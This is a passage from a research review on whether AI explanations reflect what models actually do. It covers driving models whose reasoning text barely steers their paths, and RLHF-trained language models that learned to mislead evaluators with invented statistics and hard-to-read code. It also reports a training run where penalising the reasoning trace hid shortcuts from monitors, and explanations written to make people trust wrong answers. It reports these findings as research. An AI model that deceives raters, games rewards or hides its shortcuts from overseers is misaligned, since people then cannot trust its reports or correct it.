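Song and colleagues found that removing the reasoning trace or the visual input barely changed a driving model's performance, while removing the motion and route text made it perform much worse. They propose the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, which holds that the model plans its path using shortcuts in the motion and route text, and that its reasoning is a by-product of training. They also replaced the decision in the finished model's trace with an incompatible one from another scene, and the open-loop score fell from 92.56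 to 92.39.

The blind model's success also reflects how little understanding of the scene the test requires. Over three seconds, a car mostly continues what it was already doing, and an average score easily hides the moments when a reason would matter. The score also measures how good a path is, not how far it moved when the text changed. Song and colleagues mostly tested models that they had trained themselves, with the car's motion given as text in the prompt, whereas other driving VLAs take in motion differently.

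### Editing the reasons of four driving models

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean research university, measured the movement directly. In October 2026 they reported tests on the released versions of AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, with no further training. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from an Nvidia dataset, all recorded on real roads.

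For each scene they let the model write its own trace, edited the trace, and had the model produce a path from the edited version. They made five kinds of edit:

- They deleted the text.
- They replaced it with filler, a string of dots of the same length.
- They swapped in the decision sentence from another scene.
- They had a language model rewrite the decision into a different one, such as nudging left instead of right.
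- They negated the decision with a fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian became driving on because the way was clear.

They also made a paraphrase of each trace, which changed the words and kept the meaning. A model might react to any unfamiliar wording, so they subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of each edit:

$$\Delta_T(s) = D\bigl(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\bigr) - D\bigl(a_{\text{para}}(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\bigr)$$

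In this formula, $s$ is a scene and $T$ is a kind of edit. $a_T$ is the path from the edited text, $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path from the paraphrase, and $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path from the model's own text. $D$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.8 m and a paraphrase of the same text moves it by 0.2 m, then $\Delta_T$ is 0.6 m.

To judge whether 0.6 m is a lot, the researchers blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives the average results in metres, with the effect of the paraphrase subtracted from the effect of the edits.

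| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, Nvidia data | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia data | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
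| Alpamayo-1.5, Nvidia data | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The paths AutoVLA and ORION produced depended on having some text in the usual place, but fairly little on what it meant. Replacing ORION's reasons with dots moved its path more than any change of decision did, and rewriting the decision moved it slightly less than a paraphrase did. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both datasets, so the choice of scenes probably does not explain it.

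Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly when its stated decision was swapped, negated or rewritten. Rewriting had the strongest effect, at 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Alpamayo-R1 responded to the rewrite but barely to the other two edits. All three edits change the decision, so this would be odd if the model was using the meaning of the text.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling between reasoning and action is weak. The percentages support this only loosely, because they measure how far a path moved, not whether it moved the right way. How far it should move also depends on the edit. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 90 m in the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo path, but if it brakes steadily at 3 m/s² it stops after about 32 m. Changing "keep speed" to "stop" should therefore move the end of the path by more than 50 m if the planner follows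 the text, while changing a nudge from right to left should move it by only a metre or two. For Alpamayo-1.5, the rewritten decisions moved the end of the path by an average of 2.09 m more than a paraphrase did. This average combines both kinds of edit, and it would be a full response if every edit had reversed a nudge but a weak one if many had changed driving on to stopping.

The researchers also erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. None of the new traces cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show.

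However, the paths did not always change to match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason for nudging right was a truck on the left. With the truck erased, its stated plan changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspection and do not report how common they were.

### Left, right and where the path ends

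Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs by comparing the direction stated in the text with the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and in 66 of 74 on the Nvidia data. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would give. AutoVLA's typical endpoint on DriveLM differed by about 7 m between scenes where it wrote "left" and scenes where it wrote "right", while Alpamayo-1.5's differed by 1 cm.

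The end of a path is a poor guide to a small manoeuvre, though. *Alpamayo-R1* defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary shift within the lane, and an out-of-lane nudge as a brief crossing of the line followed by a return. A car that moves right around a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane six seconds later, so the end of its path would not show the move to the right that the text described.

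Curves also cause difficulty if "left" and "right" are relative to the direction the car faces at the start. Over a distance $d$ on a curve of radius $R$, a car moves sideways by about $d^2/2R$. At 10 m/s it covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds, so on a gentle bend with a radius of 500 m it ends up about 4 m to one side just by staying in its lane. A half-metre nudge in the other direction would not change which side it ends up on.

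Curves cannot explain the whole result. Left and right bends would roughly cancel out if they were equally common whatever the text said, so nudges that lasted until the end of the path would still leave a gap of about a metre between the two groups. A gap of 1 cm suggests that the nudges had ended by then or were unrelated to the text. Measuring the largest sideways shift from the centre of the lane would help to distinguish these explanations. The result shows that a passenger who reads "nudge right" cannot predict where the car will be in six seconds, but it is weaker evidence that the car ignored the text.

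The same caution applies to AutoVLA's high score. A 7 m gap suggests that many of its scenes involved real turns, which are easy to measure. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can both follow it without either influencing the other. The editing test gives some evidence that this happens.

### Agreement without influence, and influence without agreement

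Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber AV Labs measured agreement and influence separately in *VLADriveBench* (June 2026). They tested ORION and the same two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each scene had a single feature that mattered, such as a pedestrian or a red light.

To measure agreement, the researchers labeled both the text and the planned action as accelerating, holding speed or slowing down, and allowed more than one label when the meaning was ambiguous. They counted a moment as agreement if the two sets of labels overlapped. ORION had the highest agreement overall, from 74% to 100% depending on the scene and the distance to the feature. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell as low as 13%, when it was between 10 and 20 m from a stopped car blocking its lane.

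ORION's text matched its actions, even though it often described the scene incorrectly. In scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, the text included objects that weren't there between 50% and 72% of the time, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. Within 10 m of a red light, the text gave the wrong colour nearly half the times it mentioned the light.

To test whether each model's text influenced its path, the researchers replaced the text and kept everything else the same. They first checked the procedure by feeding each model its own text back, which left Alpamayo's path unchanged and shifted ORION's by less than 2 mm.

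The researchers then gave ORION a trace that it had written itself and that made it slow down. Using this trace at every step shortened the planned path 81.9% of the time, by an average of 0.437 m over three seconds. The trace recommended keeping the current speed, so the text was affecting the plan, but not through its meaning. Shuffling the words at random still shortened the path 81.4% of the time, by an average of 0.429 m. Replacing every word with "depicts", which ORION used in all its scene descriptions on that road, raised the average reduction to 0.846 m, nearly twice the original effect.

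Texts about a pedestrian in the lane, an animal in the lane or a red light should have slowed ORION, but each made it plan a longer path, which means a higher planned speed. With the pedestrian text in place for a whole drive, ORION averaged 8.17 m/s instead of 6.45 m/s. An engineer who had seen only ORION's agreement scores would probably not have expected this.

Alpamayo-1.5's path changed with the meaning of its reasoning text. On an empty road, a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian shortened its two-second path by an average of 0.346 m, and one about stopping for a car shortened it by 0.391 m. A sentence about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.083 m. The braking effects built up when the simulated car drove the paths. After 5.9 seconds with the sentence about stopping for a car, it had travelled 20.1 m less than with the model's own text. The accelerating sentence had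 no clear effect over the same period.

Nguyen and colleagues then put real obstacles in the simulated road and gave Alpamayo-1.5 a false text about accelerating because the road was clear. The car had stopped in every trial with its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. The researchers suggest that text can override vision when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when it fills much of the view. Four trials per case are enough to show that such a limit exists, but too few to show much about where it lies.

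The crashes show that faithful reasoning carries a risk, because if the trace steers the car, a mistake in the trace can too. ORION's driving doesn't depend on what its text means, which makes the text useless as an explanation but also means that a statement that the road is clear won't by itself make ORION speed up.

### Conflicting verdicts on Alpamayo

Nguyen and colleagues describe the influence of Alpamayo-1.5's text as strong, while Manalu and colleagues found it weak. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measure strength. Nguyen and colleagues use Cohen's $d$, which divides the average effect by how much the effect varies. For the sentence about a stopped car it was about −1, which by convention is large. But the effect on a single plan was only 0.391 m, about 2% of the 17 m a car would cover in two seconds at the simulator's top speed of 8.5 m/s. The effect became large over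 repeated plans, because each slightly slower plan started from a speed that earlier plans had already reduced. Manalu and colleagues evaluated single paths on recorded footage, where the effect can't accumulate.

The two studies also tested different behaviour. All of Uber's replacement texts for Alpamayo were about speed, while the KAIST result that looks worst for Alpamayo, 71 of 155, was about left and right. Perhaps the model's speed depends partly on its text and its lane position depends on the images. That would fit both results, but neither study tested it. Manalu and colleagues changed decisions about both speed and direction, and reported the results together.

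The simulator probably also exaggerated the text's influence. Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real footage, so CARLA's artificial images are unfamiliar to it, and a model that has trouble interpreting images may rely more on the text. On one empty suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about nonexistent speed bumps and animals and failed to finish the route in all four attempts, but it finished every time with the accelerating sentence in place. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call their effect sizes upper bounds and expect vision to matter more on real footage. They are more confident in the direction of the effects than in their size.

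In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that the text they gave a driving model had no influence on the path it planned. They took a real scene in which a car accelerates through a green light and gave Alpamayo-1.5 five conflicting texts, including one about braking for a red light and another about turning left. The planned paths were practically identical, even when the researchers hid the images and the car's motion from the model, leaving the text as its main source of information.

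The result comes from a single scene, and the researchers judged the paths by eye. The complete lack of response with everything else hidden is also surprising, because Alpamayo-1.5 responded to edited text in both of the other studies. Alpamayo's action expert reads stored signals rather than the words themselves, so an experimenter who replaces the words has to make sure that the stored signals change too. Nguyen and colleagues did this by running the new text through the model token by token. If this step failed, the result would look the same as if the text had no effect on the model's actions. However, another driving model, OpenREAD, did respond to the new texts in the same experiment once the researchers hid the images, so the method can detect an influence in at least one model.

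The KAIST and Uber studies' findings overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the meaning of ORION's text has little effect on its path, and that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to meaning more consistently than Alpamayo-R1 does. Nguyen and colleagues credit the extra training for the difference between the two Alpamayo models, but they also report that Alpamayo-1.5 has a stronger language model and learned from more data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. On the evidence so far, Alpamayo-1.5's text probably has a modest influence on its speed in real traffic, but nobody has shown that it has much influence on its direction. A good test would be to give the model new speed and direction texts separately on real footage and record which way the path moves.

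### Why agreement between text and action is weak evidence

A driving VLA's text and path can agree without either depending on the other, because both depend on the same images. Similarly, a passenger who comments on the driving will nearly always agree with the driver. The passenger can say "we're stopping for the light" and be right without touching the brake, because both people can see the light. ORION's high agreement looks like a case of this, and AutoVLA's may be another.

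Some agreement also comes from how often the car speeds up. Between 2 and 4 m/s, ORION's text was about speeding up far more often than slowing down, and the car usually did speed up. Nguyen and colleagues' counts for these two kinds of text imply that the text and the action matched 93% of the time. Pairing them at random would have given about 74%. The difference shows that the text and the action are related, but not whether one causes the other.

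Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Alpamayo often started braking early and was already crawling when it neared an obstacle. Its text still listed slowing down as the decision while the planner held a low speed, so the comparison counted this as a mismatch. The text may well have helped slow the car a few seconds earlier.

Developers also cannot assume that a model with a good grasp of cause and effect will act on it. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models about causes in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red, and separately measured how accurately each model planned. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.1), and the best planner ranked seventh on the questions. Alpamayo-1.5 sometimes shifted its path in the right direction for a hypothetical change even when its written answer was wrong.

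Replacing the text is better evidence because it changes nothing else. But even a clear effect shows only that the text is one cause of the path. Blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo-1.5's path about five times as far as the strongest edit to its text did, so much of what decides the path may never appear in the text. Chen and colleagues' hint test was designed to find such omissions. A version for cars would have to change something in the scene that affects the path and check whether the text mentions it.

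Agreement between the text and the path is also least informative about the situations in which an operator most needs the display. In ordinary driving, the images and the car's recent motion nearly always point to the same action, so the text and the path will match even if one depends on the images and the other on the motion. Song and colleagues made these inputs conflict by reversing the sideways part of the car's recorded movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, while keeping the images unchanged. In every output they inspected, the model gave correct reasons for going one way and planned a path that went the other. A faulty motion sensor could create a similar conflict on the road.

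## How explanations come to be shaped for approval instead of accuracy

When a system's stated reasons have little effect on what it does, their wording can change without hurting its performance. Readers' approval is one thing that shapes the wording. Developers train language models on readers' ratings, attackers want users to go along with a wrong answer, and suppliers want customers to trust the product. All of them gain when an explanation convinces people, whether or not it is accurate.

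Suppose a reader accepts or rejects each of a system's answers after reading the explanation. The share of answers that the reader accepts is

$$A = c\,p_{\text{right}} + (1-c)\,p_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of answers that are correct, and $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the chances that the reader accepts a correct answer and a wrong one. If half the answers are correct and the reader accepts 80% of those and 40% of the wrong ones, then $A$, the share of all answers accepted, is 60%. A developer could raise $A$ to 70% by making three quarters of the answers correct, or by writing explanations that persuade the reader to accept 60% of the wrong answers. A reward based on $A$ would be the same in both cases, and on hard tasks the second may be much easier to achieve.

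### Training on people's ratings

Many language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model better at defending wrong answers.

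In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten college students had ten minutes to judge whether the program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

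For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards. One imitated earlier evaluators' judgements of answers and arguments on this kind of question, and the other imitated the general preferences of people who compare chatbots online. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

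| Task and reward | Rise in share of outputs accepted | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

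The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely increased the share of correct outputs in any of the three cases.

These numbers also show how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Accepting one more wrong output raises both the acceptance rate and the error rate, while accepting one more correct output raises acceptance and lowers errors. So if the share of correct outputs stayed fixed, the increase in accepted wrong outputs is half the sum of the two rises. For programming, that is half the sum of 14.3 and 14.4, or about 14.35 points, which accounts for the entire gain in approval. In the first reading case, it is 10.8 points, more than the 6.0-point gain in approval, so evaluators must also have accepted fewer correct answers than before. Their final error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

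Wen and colleagues ruled out carelessness as an explanation, because the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the untrained one. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests the problem was the reward and not reinforcement learning itself.

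Before training, the models often defended wrong answers badly, for example by arguing for one choice and then choosing the other. After training, their arguments were more consistent and the evidence they made up was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. The models' programs also became harder to read, so the student evaluators relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

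A detector that reads a model's internal signals did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval. It had worked almost perfectly on a different model, which had been deliberately trained to write flawed code. Developers therefore can't assume that a tool that catches planted deception will also catch misleading habits that training produced by accident.

Both models were small, with seven billion parameters each, and current models would get many more of the questions right. The percentages are therefore out of date, but the incentive remains wherever raters cannot easily check an answer. Later work on other tasks is consistent with this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied an AI assistant in a marketplace and found that paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, did more damage to users' decisions after RLHF, although vague wording did less. *Gaslight, Gatekeep,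 V1-V3* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues in which the models that stand in for human raters favoured answers that flatter or agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

### Penalising what a model writes

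Training can also teach a model what to leave out of its reasoning trace. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that penalized shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the trace as well.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning trace during training, while solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

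Anyone monitoring this run by searching the trace for talk of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned shortcuts rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80. Most shortcuts were therefore still mentioned in the trace, apparently in far fewer words.

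In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the trace, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it is hard to judge from a single small run how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

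A carmaker could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose test passengers give low marks to captions that admit uncertainty, such as "object ahead unclear", and the carmaker trains the model on those marks. The marks could improve because the model detects objects more clearly, or because it leaves out the admission and drives exactly as before. The Google result suggests that developers should expect some of these omissions.

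Some models can also change their traces on request, and the better they are at this, the less a clean trace proves about how they reached a decision. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

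### Explanations written to mislead

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) considers an attacker who controls the explanation that a user reads but cannot change the question or the system's answer. In a clinical decision tool, for example, this could be someone who has gained access to the central settings for how the tool words its explanations. The attacker succeeds if the user keeps trusting a wrong answer.

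The researchers recruited 205 people from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark covering subjects from medicine to law. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation, and 30 of the 40 answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether they based the rating mainly on the explanation, their own knowledge, their general view of AI or something else.

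The explanations, which a language model wrote, varied along four dimensions: the kind of reasoning, the type of evidence, the tone and the visual format. To measure an explanation's effect, Fan and colleagues define a trust miscalibration gap:

$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u\bigl[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_u\bigl[T(u,q,e_B(q))\bigr]$$

$T$ is the trust that user $u$ reports on question $q$, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over users. $e_A(q,s)$ is the misleading explanation with framing $s$, and $e_B(q)$ is the honest one. A gap of zero means that people trust wrong answers as much as right ones. If average trust were 5 for right answers and 2 for wrong answers, the gap would be −3. A more negative gap means that people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

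Participants said they had relied on the explanation about 65% of the time. In those cases, they rated wrong answers at 4.53 and right answers at 4.59, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who relied on their own knowledge distinguished right from wrong answers much better, rating wrong answers at 4.47 and right ones at 5.76.

Another analysis by Fan and colleagues, covering all the ratings, found that participants trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. The near-zero gap comes from the ratings for which participants gave the explanation as their reason. Someone who noticed a mistake might well have given a different reason.

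The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of framing. The definition compares a framed explanation with an unframed one, but the experiment's honest and misleading explanations used the same templates and differed mainly in whether the answer was right. The gap therefore reflects how poorly people distinguished right from wrong answers that came with similar explanations. Measuring how much worse they did because of the explanations would require a group that saw wrong answers without explanations.

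Misleading explanations worked best when they resembled neutral expert writing with authoritative evidence. With the most effective combination, people trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than right ones. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse than a neutral tone, so a user who has learned to distrust salesmanship would miss the most effective misleading explanations.

Participants' trust depended heavily on how hard an answer was to check. On easy questions, they rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.69 and in right ones at 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in the biology, medicine and health category (5.10, against 4.76 for right answers) and in business. In mathematics, history and law, they trusted wrong answers about a point less than right ones.

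Younger participants and those with less formal education distinguished least between right and wrong answers. The gap in ratings (wrong minus right) was −0.14 for people aged 18 to 24 and −1.07 for those 65 and over, though the older group was small. It was −0.19 for people without a degree and close to −0.6 for those with a bachelor's or master's. Fan and colleagues also count people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, since they gave wrong answers the highest ratings, averaging 4.61. But they also trusted right answers more than others did, rating them 5.78, so their gap of −1.17 was one of the largest in the study.

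Two earlier experiments tested misleading explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) misled legal experts about a model for bail decisions by showing them explanations that left out its use of race and gender. Their expertise did not protect them, because the explanations hid the facts they would have objected to. Danry and colleagues (2025) asked people about true and false news headlines. Their experiment included a system that gave a wrong verdict without explaining it, a comparison that Fan and colleagues lack. Adding a deceptive explanation shifted people's beliefs further than the wrong verdict alone. Explanations whose logic did not support the verdict were less persuasive.

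### When the supplier gains from trust

A supplier can benefit from a reassuring explanation without lying. Interface designers call designs that steer users towards what benefits the company "dark patterns", such as letting users subscribe with one click but requiring a phone call to cancel. Chromik and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to explanations, arguing that demands for transparency can conflict with a company's interests, since the algorithm is often part of what it sells, and that companies may respond with explanations that do not help users. For instance, a company could hide a useful explanation behind several menus or make it too long to read.

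Explanations can also do harm when nobody intends to manipulate anyone. Ehsan and Riedl (2021) call these cases explainability pitfalls. In their example, people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in a robot's numerical explanations, even when they could not say what the numbers meant. A designer who added such numbers to show how the robot worked would have raised trust without giving people a good reason for it.

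A pitfall and a dark pattern can look the same from the outside, and a supplier can move from one to the other by measuring the wrong thing. A robotaxi company might try two styles of caption and keep the one that leads fewer passengers to press the stop button. Passengers are better off if that style reduces needless stops, but the car is more dangerous if it reduces stops that passengers were right to ask for. The company cannot tell these outcomes apart by counting button presses, just as the reward $A$ does not separate better answers from more persuasive ones. Asking users which caption they prefer has the same weakness, since the drivers in Koo and colleagues' simulator did not prefer the message that went with the best steering.

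Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, propose measuring success instead by whether users delegate, check and intervene when they should. They note that language models can sound confident and warm whether or not they are competent. A true but selective explanation can still mislead, so checking each caption for false statements would not be enough. Someone would have to compare the displayed explanation with what the system actually relied on, which requires access that customers rarely have.

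### From quizzes to machines

People in these experiments judged text rather than controlling a machine, and in the study by Fan and colleagues they only reported how much they trusted it. Israelsen and Ahmed warned that reported trust can rise while behaviour stays the same. The verdicts Wen and colleagues collected are somewhat closer to reliance, because evaluators had to accept or reject each answer and earned less when they were wrong.

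Some differences should make operators harder to mislead. A caption saying the lane is clear is not very persuasive to a driver who can see a lorry in it. Participants who used their own knowledge were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones than those who relied on the explanation, and trained operators know a lot about their machines. A five-word caption also leaves little room for invented statistics or a long, consistent argument.

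Other differences point the opposite way. The evaluators had three to ten minutes per answer, whereas a driver may have a second or two. Three quarters of the answers in Fan and colleagues' study were wrong, which gave participants many chances to become suspicious, and their average trust fell slightly over the session, from about 4.9 to 4.5. A system good enough to put into service will be right nearly all the time, so its operator will get far less practice at spotting mistakes.

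Fan and colleagues suggest that their estimates are a lower bound for more complex settings with time pressure, but they acknowledge that trained professionals may respond differently. The experiment does not show whether the setting or the training would matter more, so the size of the effect on operators is unknown.

The findings probably apply best to operators who cannot easily see what the explanation describes. The supervisor of the convoy vehicle, for example, reads why the planner prefers one route over another but cannot see the pursuer or most of the road network. A remote operator reviewing a robotaxi's explanation for stopping, or an investigator reading its log after a collision, is in a similar position. They have more time than a driver, but like the participants answering hard questions, they have little to judge the answer by except the explanation.

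The lesson about training carries over more directly, because it concerns how developers build a model rather than who reads its output. Rewarding a driving model for captions that raters like, or penalising it for captions they dislike, puts the same pressure on the text as in the language-model experiments. Most captions describe ordinary situations where the text raters prefer is also correct, so tests on typical driving could easily miss the loss of accuracy.

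## Why people misread explanations that are accurate

An accurate explanation of a wrong answer gives the system's real reasons for it, so it protects readers from the mistake only if they notice that the reasons are bad. In several large experiments, people often failed to notice, and in some of these experiments the explanation made the mistake harder to catch.

### Taking an explanation as a sign that the answer is right

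Readers tend to treat the presence of an explanation as evidence of competence, and Eiband and colleagues (2019) found this even when the explanation had no content. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured how explanations affect people's decisions. They recruited 1,626 people online for one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were mostly positive, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition.

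Many earlier studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but in those studies the AI was far better at the task than the people were. In one study that Bansal and colleagues cite, people judged deceptive hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help and explanations, while the AI alone reached 87%. In a task like that, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's answers will raise their accuracy, and using the AI alone would be more accurate still. For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues therefore picked examples on which the AI was about as good as a person, getting 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right.

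Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words that LIME had picked out as most influential. For the LSAT questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for the AI's answer.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which also beat the AI alone. Adding highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. In the other two tasks, adding explanations was also not significantly better than showing the AI's answer and confidence alone.

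These averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = r\,u - (1-r)\,w$$

where $r$ is the share of the AI's answers that are right, $u$ is the gain in accuracy on those answers, and $w$ is the loss on the wrong ones. With $r$ at 84%, a gain of one point on right answers makes up for a loss of about five points on wrong ones. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the same gain would make up for a loss of 99 points. A team that tracks only average accuracy could therefore miss a large rise in overreliance, especially if its system rarely fails.

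The experiment is better evidence about the effect of having an explanation than about how people misread accurate ones. LIME only approximates a model's reasons, and a person wrote the LSAT arguments to support the answer, so they had no connection to how the AI had reached it.

### Missing a mistake in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing people the entire model. The model priced New York apartments by multiplying each feature, such as floor area, by a fixed amount and adding up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the final price. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same price, so only the presentation differed.

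The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Everyone practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then saw twelve more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual one-bedrooms, a real one with two bathrooms and an invented one with three. The model priced both too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

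People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Yet they followed it no more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. On the three-bathroom apartment, they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see the workings. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results. In Israelsen and Ahmed's terms, the display helped people predict the system but made them worse at judging its competence.

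The screen showed that the model added $350,000 per bathroom, and a reader could have worked out that this made little sense for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings nearly disappeared. In the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight features and their amounts had the most to read and was the worst at predicting the model's estimates. Its own price estimates were also the least accurate of the groups with a model.

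The workings were only part of the problem, because even people who had the model but couldn't see its workings overpriced the odd apartments compared with people who had no model. The model's estimates probably pulled theirs upwards. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they had heard of the model. Those who later saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than people who saw them in the first two experiments.

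### Reading too much into a display

People also overestimate how much they learn from a display, as Kaur and colleagues (2020) found with data scientists who used interpretability tools. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study similarly overestimated how much explanations helped them. In one version, they saw explanations written by a person, which also gave reasons for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these explanations rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% on book reviews, and 63% and 45% on the LSAT. The people with explanations were not significantly more accurate on any of the three tasks.

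Stated confidence can be similarly uninformative. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output, by 0.25 on a five-point scale. They didn't follow the predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence did not appear again in the second experiment.

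Users can even see trends that are not there. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review the output of systems whose accuracy never changed. People thought a system that drew boxes around objects in images was getting worse, and one that sorted texts by topic and listed the words most relevant to each was getting better. Telling people that the image system was learning from their corrections made no significant difference. The researchers link the contrast to the task, since a box is either in the right place or not, while the choice of relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. A reader who finds a word list sensible may be judging how well it matches their own view, which is weak evidence that the system is right.

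### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

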